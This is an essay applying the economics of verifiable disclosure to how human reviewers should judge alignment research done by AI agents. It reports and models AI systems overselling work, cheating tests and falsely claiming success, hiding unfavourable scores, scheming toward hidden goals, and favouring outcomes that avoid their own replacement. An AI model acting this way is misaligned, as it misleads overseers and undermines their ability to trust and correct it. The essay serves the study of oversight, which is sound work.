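# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and checkable claims in alignment research

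## Checkable claims and an adviser with its own interests

Verifiable disclosure, a topic in the economics of information, concerns advisers who want to influence a decision and can prove some of what they know. Its best-known result, unraveling, is that under certain conditions a listener can push such an adviser into revealing everything by assuming the worst about anything left unproved. Economists worked this out at the start of the 1980s, with sellers and company managers in mind. The same problem now arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Developers hand part of that research to AI systems, and human reviewers have to decide how much of it to believe.

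### Sellers, buyers and test reports

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a customer who needs a new furnace. The salesman brings out a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime, including fuel, than some competing models. In the field's terms, the salesman is the sender, the informed party who wants to influence a decision, and the customer is the receiver, who knows less and has to decide. The hidden fact is what the furnace will really cost to run. Milgrom calls situations like this persuasion games.

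A verifiable claim is one that the sender can make only if it is true, because the receiver can check it. A report from an independent testing laboratory comes close, since the customer can telephone the laboratory to confirm it. Cheap talk costs nothing and cannot be checked, so a sender can use it whether or not it is true. A seller's claim that a product "practically pays for itself" is an example. Jiang's Duke University lecture notes, *Communication games between managers and market*, add an intermediate case, costly misreporting, in which a sender can depart from the truth but bears a cost for doing so.

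Verifiability rules out lying, but it still lets people withhold information. In Jiang's version, anything a manager discloses must be truthful, but the manager can disclose nothing. Milgrom's salesman could likewise show an accurate chart that omits the cheapest competitor.

To see what receivers should believe, suppose that half of all furnaces are thrifty and half wasteful, and that a thrifty one saves its owner $4,000 over its life. Suppose first that sellers can make claims but not prove them. If customers paid $4,000 extra on hearing "this one is thrifty", every seller would say it, and customers would be wrong half the time, so they would stop believing it. Economists look for an equilibrium, a state in which each side's behavior is its best reply to the other's and the receiver's beliefs fit how the sender actually behaves. In this case, customers in equilibrium ignore the claim and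 pay $2,000 extra, the average saving, for any furnace.

Now suppose every seller has a laboratory report that nobody can forge. Sellers of efficient furnaces show their reports and collect the full $4,000. Sellers of wasteful furnaces withhold theirs, so customers correctly infer that those furnaces are wasteful and pay nothing extra. Neither sellers nor customers can gain by acting differently. If there are many grades of furnace instead of two, the same reasoning continues down the scale, a process called unraveling.

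All of this assumes a conflict of interest. Jiang notes that managers who shared the market's objectives would always disclose the whole truth. A friend who knows about furnaces and has no stake in the sale can tell the customer which one to buy.

### The plan to automate alignment research

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the basic idea in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Developers would train an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

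The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that building superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work. If AI labor speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labor, the humans will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also thinks the intermediate goal is easier, since an AI researcher at the level of top human experts should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence, and can help with the remaining work once it exists.

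By September 2026, the automation of AI research in general was well under way. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). It also said that its AI agents did three days of work for every one by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These figures come from the developers and cover AI research as a whole, so the share for alignment research alone could be quite different.

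Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketch how the plan would run over successive generations of AI. Copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their work feeds into an overall safety assessment, which at its simplest is one number:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

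Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. The chain must start with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and the hope is that each step up in capability is small enough for the current generation to handle.

Early on, people choose the research targets and put the safety assessment together themselves, much of it from experiments that agents ran. Later, the agents propose the research directions and increasingly write the assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at this later stage to a funding body that reads the results of a grant.

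A small part of this has already happened. In August 2026 Anthropic described giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a training method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the company's full procedure, reached 72 percent. But Sonnet 5's task was to repair its successor, and test scores could measure how well it did. Judging whether the successor is safe is a different and harder task.

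### How interests diverge without a plot

An AI system can be a sender with interests of its own without scheming. Developers train models partly on human approval. People score the outputs, or a model that imitates their scores does, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. This rewards good work when reviewers can tell it from bad work, but otherwise it rewards work that looks right to them.

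Suppose that out of 100 research write-ups, 70 are sound, 20 contain a flaw that reviewers notice, and 10 contain a flaw that they miss. The reviewers mark down the 20 and approve the other 80. Training the model on these scores discourages only the flaws they notice. If those flaws disappear, and sound write-ups and write-ups with missed flaws take their place in proportion, the reviewers will approve every write-up even though one in eight is flawed.

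It could also get worse than one in eight. A write-up with a buried mistake will sometimes present a cleaner result than a sound one that reports its unresolved problems, and if reviewers like clean results, training favors the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar pattern, in which errors cluster where reviewers are least likely to look and may get harder to spot as training continues. They grant that human research has errors too, and human scientists also want approval. But they argue that AI-written research goes through more optimization for approval than human research does.

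In the disclosure game, a sender's interest is whatever its behavior tends to promote. A system trained on approval tends to produce output that wins approval, so winning approval counts as its interest. A reviewer should read the output the same way whether or not there is anything like a motive behind it.

There is some evidence of this tendency in current systems. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports from experience that AI systems oversell their work, downplay problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one researcher's impression, though he is well placed to judge. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely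 reported success in 29 percent of samples. Impossible tasks isolate what a system does when honest work cannot earn the reward, but they are an artificial extreme, and training on automatic tests probably contributes as much to this behavior as training on human ratings.

Using only AI systems whose interests match the reviewers' might avoid these problems, but whether the interests match is a large part of what the research has to find out. The staged plan starts by assuming that Agent 0 isn't scheming, but even a non-scheming Agent 0 would still tend to seek approval.

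### Fitting the game to the research

| In the game | Furnace sale | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Salesman | AI system that reports research |
| Receiver | Customer | Human reviewers |
| Hidden fact | What the furnace costs to run | Whether a result is sound, or whether a model is safe |
| Sender's interest | A sale at a high price | Approval of the work |
| Receiver's decision | Whether to buy, and at what price | Whether to accept the result or deploy the model |

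The comparison with the salesman fits fairly well, but not perfectly. The salesman has read the laboratory report, whereas an AI system may not know that its own argument contains a mistake. A suspicious reviewer can at best draw out what the system knows, so an error that neither has noticed will remain. Reviewers also have a power that no customer has, because their verdicts can feed back into training. Careless checking can therefore change what the system is like later.

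The rest of the argument depends most on the type of claim the AI system can make. Alignment research produces several types, one of which is the proof. For example, an AI system might prove that a piece of monitoring software records every command an agent issues, given a precise description of the software.

Experiments are another way to check a claim. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. A remote server scored every idea. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days.

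Some arguments are conceptual, meaning that neither an experiment nor a formal proof settles them. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw, such as lying about its goals, to test their detection methods. No existing test can decide whether a method that catches the planted flaw will also catch one that arises by itself, so someone has to argue that the two flaws are similar enough.

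Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experiments and mathematics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Carlsmith worries about conceptual work, where reviewers have to rely on "just thinking about it", and compares it to philosophy and futurism, which don't have much of a record of reaching agreement.

The related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks comes from a November 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear tests of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such tests, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, since anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write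 down the rule. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when people make systematic errors in judging them, as when deciding what a research paper implies.

Alignment research involves unusually many fuzzy tasks. Someone who wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. The corresponding test for alignment would be to deploy a possibly dangerous system and see whether it does harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK institute's alignment team, suggests that tasks may be fuzzy partly because their outcomes can't be tested safely. So researchers use proxies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, defend this for familiar problems such as deception, which already have public benchmarks, because researchers can judge a fix by an objective score instead of relying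 on a fallible person. The score does seem objective, but Anthropic, summarizing the same research, concedes that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and how good a proxy is remains a fuzzy question.

Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgment calls. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the transcript.

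Crispness, a property of tasks, also differs from verifiability, which is a property of claims. Anyone with the code can rerun an experiment and confirm a score of 0.97, but the rerun won't show how many other attempts the agent made first, or whether the method would work on a system much smarter than its supervisors. A flawless proof about monitoring software can rest on a wrong description of the software. A conceptual argument is not pure cheap talk, because a careful reader can sometimes find the flaw in a bad one. Which of these outputs are like the laboratory report, in that an AI system could make the claim only if it were true?

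## 1980–1981: the argument for full disclosure

Whether a proof or a test score can stand in for the laboratory report depends on what the report does in the argument. Economists came to that argument by studying the used-car market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered a market in which sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"). Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so many don't sell.

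With enough grades of car, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so nearly every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car on offer is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no trade takes place.

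Akerlof lists some institutions that reduce the problem of uncertain quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licenses, but doesn't model what happens when sellers can prove the quality of what they sell. Four papers modeled this between 1978 and 1981.

### From certificates to persuasion games

Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, examined certification as an alternative to leaving the market, using examples from the labor market. Workers of above-average quality lose out when employers pay everyone the average, so they have a reason to get certified. Once they do, the average among the rest falls, and the next-best workers have the same reason. Viscusi writes that the process "unravels from the top down". The best sellers also leave the pool first in Akerlof's used-car market, but they do so by withdrawing from sale rather than by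 proving their quality.

Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied bidders who want to buy a company's shares and may have to state their purpose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended their result to product quality. He deliberately chose a hard case, a monopolist selling a new product to customers who have never dealt with the firm and never will again. When sellers compete, the good ones will fairly obviously set themselves apart, but this seller has no rivals and no reputation to protect. Grossman thought it "remarkable" that it would still disclose everything.

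Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, put the argument in game-theoretic terms and introduced persuasion games. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a larger commission the more the customer buys. As in the furnace sale, the salesman can withhold data but can't falsify them. Jiang credits Grossman and Milgrom with finding the result independently, though each cites an early draft of the other's paper.

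### Five qualities

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and that customers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. The seller holds a certificate that proves the quality, and can show it or say nothing.

| Qualities still silent | What customers pay for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
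| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Customers might at first infer nothing from silence and pay a silent seller the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by showing their certificates. But if they do, only sellers with a 1, a 2 or a 3 stay silent, and customers who realize this will pay 2. A seller with a 3, who had nothing to gain from disclosing before, now discloses too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 discloses as well. The seller with a 1 gets 1 either way.

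These rounds are steps in reasoning and don't have to be played out over time. A customer who has thought them through goes straight to the last row and responds to silence by paying 1. This is skeptical inference, which means believing the worst that is consistent with what the sender has shown.

If quality can take any value in a range, the steps never run out. Jiang's example is a firm worth anything from 0 to 1. The market first pays 1/2 for silence, then 1/4, then 1/8, and never quite gets to zero. A shortcut settles the matter. Suppose firms worth more than some cutoff v* disclose and firms worth less stay silent. A firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two, so v* has to equal the price of silence, which is the average value of the silent firms:

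v* = E[v | v ≤ v*]

When all values are equally likely, that average is v*/2. Since v* must equal v*/2, it is zero, so every firm worth more than zero discloses.

### Vague but true statements

Sellers in the example either prove everything or say nothing, but real sellers also make claims that are true though vague. In the general version of the game, the seller may name any set of possible qualities that includes the true one. The set can range from the true quality alone, which is full disclosure, to every possible quality, which is the same as silence.

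Grossman gives the example of a sealed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, customers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The same reasoning applies to claims that don't give a range. If a seller in the five-quality example says "it's either a 2 or a 5", customers should take it to be a 2, since anyone with a 5 would prove it.

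A skeptical customer assumes the product has the lowest quality in whatever set the seller names. Any true set includes the real quality, so its lowest quality can't exceed the real one, and no true statement can earn the seller more than the real quality is worth. The seller earns that full amount by proving the exact quality or by saying it is "at least" that high, and customers infer the real quality either way. Since sellers can't do better and customers' beliefs are correct, full disclosure is an equilibrium.

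### Why no other outcome survives

The game could have other equilibria in which sellers successfully hide something. Milgrom's proof rules these out, and it applies to the five-quality example in two steps.

First, every seller can prove the exact quality. A seller with quality q will therefore never accept less than q in equilibrium:

payment(q) ≥ q, for every q

Second, customers make no mistakes on average. After any given statement, they pay the average quality of the sellers who make it. Averaged over all sellers, then, payment must equal quality:

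average payment = average quality

In the example, the first step means that the five payments are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. The second means that the payments average 3, so they add up to exactly 15. No seller can receive more than the product is worth, because another seller would then have to receive less. Each seller therefore receives exactly q, and sellers with different qualities must make different statements, because the same statement would earn them the same payment. The proof works for any number of qualities and any probabilities, because overpayments that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero.

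Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) describe the same idea in terms of pools in *From Design to Disclosure*. Whenever sellers of different quality make the same statement, customers pay a price based on their average quality. The best seller in the pool raises that price for the weaker ones, but would do better by leaving.

Skeptical inference also follows from the proof, so there is no need to assume that customers are suspicious by temperament. Suppose they would pay more than 2 on hearing "it's either a 2 or a 5". A seller with a 2 would then say it and get more than 2, which the proof rules out. The same goes for every other vague statement, including ones that no seller makes in equilibrium. Customers therefore have to assume the worst, and they lose nothing by it, because the assumption is never unfair to the sellers who actually stay silent.

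Milgrom had to exclude the case in which the buyer buys the same amount whatever the salesman reports. The salesman then has no reason to report anything useful, and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring reports that are never useful. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the most basic kind. But a buyer who did receive proof of excellent quality would want to act on it. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter notion, sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to every possible report. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran laboratory experiments on a game with the same five qualities, and its only sequential equilibrium is the one at the bottom of the table.

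### What the proof assumes

The argument is short partly because it assumes a good deal. There are six main assumptions.

- (A) The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence. Otherwise silence might mean that there is nothing to show. Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- (B) Disclosure is free. Grossman notes that the theorem doesn't hold if it is costly.
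- (C) The sender can prove the exact truth and can't prove anything false. The check may come later. A diamond seller who guarantees the stone's weight in writing, with a right of return, meets the condition.
- (D) The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push. "The worst" means whatever the sender least wants the receiver to believe, and for a salesman that is low quality. As Ali and colleagues note, Grossman and Milgrom both assume that every sender wants to move beliefs in the same direction.
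- (E) The receiver's response rises with every improvement in belief. A receiver who only accepts or rejects may not satisfy this, because a sender whose work would pass anyway gains nothing by proving that it is excellent.
- (F) The receiver understands the evidence and draws the inference.

Milgrom secures (E) through the buyer's tastes. The buyer gets θF(q) from q units of quality θ, where F rises more and more slowly, and keeps buying until one more unit is worth only its price p:

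E[θ] · F′(q) = p

Any rise in expected quality E[θ] then leads to a somewhat larger order and a larger commission. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, shows that the result holds for a much broader class of receivers with diminishing marginal utility. The sender must still be able to prove any true statement and always want to push the receiver in the same direction.

Economists have since relaxed these assumptions one by one, often finding that some senders do better by keeping quiet. Experiments have also tested whether people draw the inference in (F). Grossman already recognized a practical difficulty close to (A). The theorem suits a buyer who has a few specific facts to ask about, but a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask and so won't notice what is missing. Grossman thought this was the best case for laws that force sellers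 to disclose. Such laws add nothing where disclosure is free and the buyer knows what to ask, though Grossman urged "extreme caution" in applying that conclusion where disclosure has a cost.

Grossman also has a result for sellers who can't prove their quality at all, so that (C) fails. It requires a later event that everyone can observe, such as a breakdown. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to its buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays $6,000 on a breakdown, so the buyer is equally well off either way and doesn't need to know how reliable the car is. If the buyer dislikes risk, a full warranty is the most efficient contract available, so a seller could gain from offering less cover only at the buyer's expense. The buyer can therefore treat a partial warranty much like a missing certificate and refuse it.

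### The sender's motives

Nothing in the list requires the sender to be honest or to want what the receiver wants. The seller with a 5 discloses to get a higher price, and would sell a 1 for the same price if they could. The proof depends on this self-interest. If sellers didn't care what customers believed, a seller with a 5 might stay silent, and customers could conclude nothing from silence.

Grossman stresses that customers don't have to learn from experience which sellers keep quiet, because they can work it out from what each seller stands to gain. This makes the argument attractive for judging a new AI system, which may have no track record, or one earned on easier work.

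### An AI agent with a logged test score

Suppose an AI agent has devised a safety training method and tested it once on 100 problems. A server that the agent can't alter ran the test and logged a score between 0 and 100. The reviewers know that the test took place, and they will give the method more computing time the better they expect it to be. The agent's training has made it tend to write reports that get more computing time. The agent can quote the log entry in its report or leave it out.

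The reviewers should read a report with no score as a 0, and one that says "above 60" as a 61. An agent with a 74 then does best by quoting the 74, and the same goes for every score above 0, so the reviewers learn the result whatever the agent's interests are.

The agent doesn't have to reason this out. If reviewers consistently mark down reports with missing scores, training on their marks should favor reports that include the scores. It matters that the agent ran the test only once, because an agent that can choose which of many runs to report faces a different disclosure problem, which Milgrom's paper also discusses.

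Reviewers with access to the log could look up the score themselves, and for a single test they should. The rule is more useful when they have hundreds of these reports, because they need to check only the scores that agents quote and can count each missing score as a zero.

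## 1982 onward: conditions under which silence pays

An agent that has run one free, logged test has no good reason to hide the score from reviewers who know about the test. If any of these conditions changes, some agents may do better by leaving the score out. From 1982 onward, economists worked out which senders would stay silent in such cases. The algebra is short if quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and receivers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, as in the earlier examples.

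### When proof has a cost

Suppose that showing the certificate costs c, perhaps because a laboratory charges a fee. A seller with quality v who discloses keeps v − c. If everyone below a cutoff t stays silent, buyers pay t/2 for silence, and a seller exactly at the cutoff is indifferent:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

When disclosure costs 0.1, sellers with a quality below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1 each, which is their average quality. Buyers who still assumed that silent sellers had zero quality would be wrong. A seller with a quality of 0.15 could sell for 0.15 by disclosing, but would keep only 0.05 after paying for the proof. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

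*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this kind of model to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Jovanovic's paper, *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes from the model that markets produce too much disclosure. In the example, sellers receive 0.5 on average whether or not anyone discloses, but four out of five pay a fee of 0.1, so the average loss is 0.08 per seller. Jovanovic favored subsidizing sales without disclosure, but warned that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. The arithmetic is also less persuasive for safety evidence, because that evidence can change what gets deployed as well as what someone pays.

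Disclosure costs don't always stop unraveling. In October 2026, Bertomeu and colleagues proved that full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the cost never exceeds the value being disclosed. A flat fee of 0.1 fails this condition because it exceeds the value of any product with quality below 0.1. A fee equal to a tenth of the product's quality meets it. If buyers paid a price P for products whose sellers stayed silent, the silent sellers would be those with qualities below P/0.9, whose average is only about 0.56P. Buyers would be overpaying at any price above zero, so silent sellers would earn nothing and everyone discloses. Akerlof's used-car market collapses in the same way, and Bertomeu and colleagues treat it as a special case of their model.

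Their condition also covers random costs that only the sender knows. Silence is then harder to interpret, because a good seller may stay silent when proof happens to be expensive, while a mediocre seller with cheap proof discloses. This seems to fit real companies. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of managers' earnings forecasts contained bad news, which a fixed cost can't explain.

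### Findings that are dangerous to publish

People may also withhold evidence because others could use it to do harm. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government but are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

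Officials had already confirmed part of this. On December 2, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). (The research in that headline is a different Anthropic paper, on newer cryptographic standards.) Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery, but the companies linked it to the American announcement in their statement.

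The companies had a good reason to withhold their methods that was unrelated to the quality of the work, so an outsider who took their silence to mean they had found little would have been wrong. A trusted checker who can see the evidence, or at least hear about it in private, can partly solve this problem. But Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so the public has to trust two governments as well as two companies.

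Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up, like the AES result, is harder to check. A working attack is therefore the easiest finding to prove, but it can also be the most dangerous to show. Alignment researchers would face the same difficulty if they found a reliable method for getting past a safety monitor.

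### When there may be nothing to show

Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, testified to the Senate in 2007 about the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. He said 64 times in four hours that he could not recall. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, use the hearing to illustrate a receiver who knows neither the facts nor whether the witness knows them.

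Bertomeu and colleagues credit Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with the basic model. A sender has evidence with probability p and otherwise has none, but can't prove having none. Senders with evidence of quality below some cutoff t pretend to be empty-handed. The silent group therefore contains people with no evidence, whose average quality is 1/2, and people hiding something, whose average is t/2. The price of silence is the average over both groups, and must equal the cutoff:

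t = [(1 − p) · 1/2 + p · t · t/2] / [(1 − p) + p · t]

Multiplying out gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p)

| Chance that the sender has evidence | Evidence that stays hidden | Silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 0.75 | Worst 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Worst 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Worst 9% | 90% |
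| 0.9999 | Worst 1% | 99% |

Because of the square root, even a small doubt about whether a sender has evidence lets a lot of evidence stay hidden. If only one sender in a hundred has none, about 9 percent of the evidence stays hidden. Getting that down to 1 percent requires reducing the doubt to one in ten thousand. Honest senders who have no evidence also suffer. At p = 0.99, they get paid 0.09 for a product that is worth 0.5 on average, because nine out of ten silent senders are hiding something.

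The cutoff is higher when both obstacles apply than when only one does. A disclosure cost of 0.1 alone gives a cutoff of 0.2, and p = 0.75 alone gives 0.33. With both, an equation that Bertomeu and colleagues adapt from Jung and Kwon gives 0.44.

An AI agent that reports test scores might excuse a missing score by saying the run crashed. If a quarter of runs crash and leave no trace, an agent with a score of 30 out of 100 does better by leaving it out. The obvious remedy is to record which runs finished, which pushes p, the probability that the agent has a score, toward 1. But this record doesn't show what else the agent knows. If the agent notices a flaw in its own argument and says nothing, reviewers can't tell whether it noticed.

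Hummel and colleagues prove, for a wide range of interests, that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when only the sender knows whether it is informed. The receiver's uncertainty also makes the sender's loyalty matter more. When the receiver knows that the sender is informed, full disclosure can work as well with a hostile sender as with a friendly one. When the receiver doesn't know, a more loyal sender is sometimes better, though under some conditions a better-informed sender is preferable however much its interests differ from the receiver's.

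### Partial proof and hidden learning

Suppose the seller in the five-quality example has a certificate that shows only whether the quality is at least 3. Sellers with a 3, a 4 or a 5 all show it and receive 4, the average. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can't, and receive 1.5. The seller with a 5 has no way to stand out. Skeptical buyers who read the certificate as a 3 would underestimate quality on average, so their reading isn't an equilibrium belief. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, credits Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) with introducing this kind of partial verifiability.

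The analysis changes if the sender also decides what to find out. The published version of *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) has an example that carries over easily to safety research. Suppose a training method has a 1 in 4 chance of being safe. An agent can investigate at no cost, and reviewers can't see how it does so. The agent gets nothing if the reviewers end up less than 40 percent confident that the method is safe, 1 point if they are between 40 and 80 percent confident, and 3 points if they are at least 80 percent confident. It can prove only that its own confidence, based on what it found, is at least 50 percent.

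If reviewers could watch the investigation, the agent would choose one that ended at either 0 or 80 percent confidence. Given the starting odds of 1 in 4, it would reach 80 percent about 31 percent of the time and average 0.94 points. But reviewers can't watch, and if they took the proof to mean 80 percent confidence, the agent could run a laxer investigation that produced the same proof more often. Reviewers therefore have to read the proof as 50 percent, the lowest confidence consistent with it. In equilibrium, the agent runs an investigation that ends at 0 or 50 percent, succeeds half the time, and averages 0.5 points.

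The agent reveals everything it has learned, but it learns only as much as the certificate rewards. Escudé shows that adding a certificate for confidence of at least 90 percent would make the agent aim for 90 percent instead and raise its average score to 0.83 points. The receiver does best when the agent can prove only complete certainty, because the agent then investigates fully and reveals what it finds. This works only if the agent can reach certainty without spending any resources, which is rarely possible in safety research. Still, the example is a good reason to worry about any fixed pass mark in a test that agents design themselves.

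### When the receiver doesn't know the sender's bias

Receivers can't assume the worst without knowing what the sender wants them to believe. Suppose an AI agent has tested another model and has a safety score for it between 0 and 1. The agent can prove the exact score or leave it out. Half of all such agents want reviewers to think the model is safe, and half want them to think it is dangerous, perhaps because they don't want it to replace them.

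If reviewers read silence as 0.5, agents of the first kind hide scores below 0.5 and agents of the second kind hide scores above it. The average hidden score is then exactly 0.5, so the reviewers' reading is correct. Half of all scores stay hidden, and a missing score tells reviewers nothing about how safe the model is. Even a modest doubt about the agent's bias has a large effect. If only one agent in ten wants to make the model look dangerous, reviewers should read silence as 0.25, and 30 percent of the scores stay hidden. In general, if a share b of agents push down, the reading of silence is

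r/(1 + r), where r = √(b/(1 − b))

This resembles the formula for missing evidence, and for a similar reason, since in both cases innocent-looking silences provide cover for the others.

The general condition, which Ali and colleagues take from Seidmann and Winter (1997), is that every message must have a "worst-case type", a sender that no other possible sender of the message would want to be mistaken for. Silence has no such type in the example, because half the agents would be happy to have their model taken for a 0. Hummel and colleagues note that the condition also fails if quality has no lower limit, because there is then no worst quality for the receiver to assume, and some senders always gain by staying silent.

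Unraveling can still work when a sender prefers high scores on some questions and low scores on others, as long as reviewers know which it prefers on each. For instance, if reviewers know that a model's objective favors high scores on safety tests and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, they could take a missing safety score as a sign of a low one and a missing capability score as a sign of a high one. Training on approval also gives reviewers some idea of which scores an agent favors. A scheming agent is harder to interpret because its objective is hidden and may sometimes favor a bad score where approval would favor a good one.

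Ali and colleagues also examine senders who never gain from revealing everything. A buyer who proves that a product is worth exactly $100 to them can expect a monopolist to charge $100, which leaves the buyer no gain from the purchase. Senders like this have no incentive to start unraveling, and Ali and colleagues show that the equilibria include almost any outcome the sender could have reached by committing in advance to what it would reveal. An agent that proves exactly how much computing time it needs, and then gets exactly that much, would be in a similar position.

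### Yes-or-no decisions

Most of the receivers so far respond to every small increase in expected quality. Suppose instead that a reviewer can only approve or reject, and approves if expected quality is at least 0.6. Quality is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the sender can make any true statement about it.

Only senders with a quality of at least 0.2 can truthfully say "at least 0.2". Their average quality is exactly 0.6, so the reviewer approves. A sender with a quality of 0.9 could prove it, but would get the same approval either way. The best senders therefore stay in the pool, whereas in Milgrom's game they break it up by leaving. The reviewer approves 80 percent of the work, and half of what gets approved falls below 0.6.

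*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova 2022) gives a courtroom example. Defendants' guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and a judge wants to convict those at least 70 percent guilty. A prosecutor who says "at least 40 percent guilty" whenever that is true wins convictions against 60 percent of defendants, though only 30 percent meet the judge's standard.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. Suppose the reviewer takes "at least 0.2" to mean 0.2 and rejects it. A sender above 0.6 can still get approval by proving the exact quality or saying "at least 0.6", but no true statement will get a sender below 0.6 approved. Nobody can gain by changing strategy, and the reviewer is right to be suspicious, because only senders below 0.6 would now have any use for the vaguer claim. Titova shows that a set of approved cases can arise in equilibrium whenever it includes everything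 the receiver would approve with full information and the receiver doesn't lose on average. In the example, any cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 can therefore arise in equilibrium.

Which of these comes about matters a lot to the reviewer. If approving work of quality v is worth v − 0.6 to the reviewer, full disclosure is worth 0.08 on average. With a cutoff of 0.2, the gains from approving good work exactly cancel the losses from approving bad work. The reviewer is then no better off than if they had rejected everything, even though every statement they received was true.

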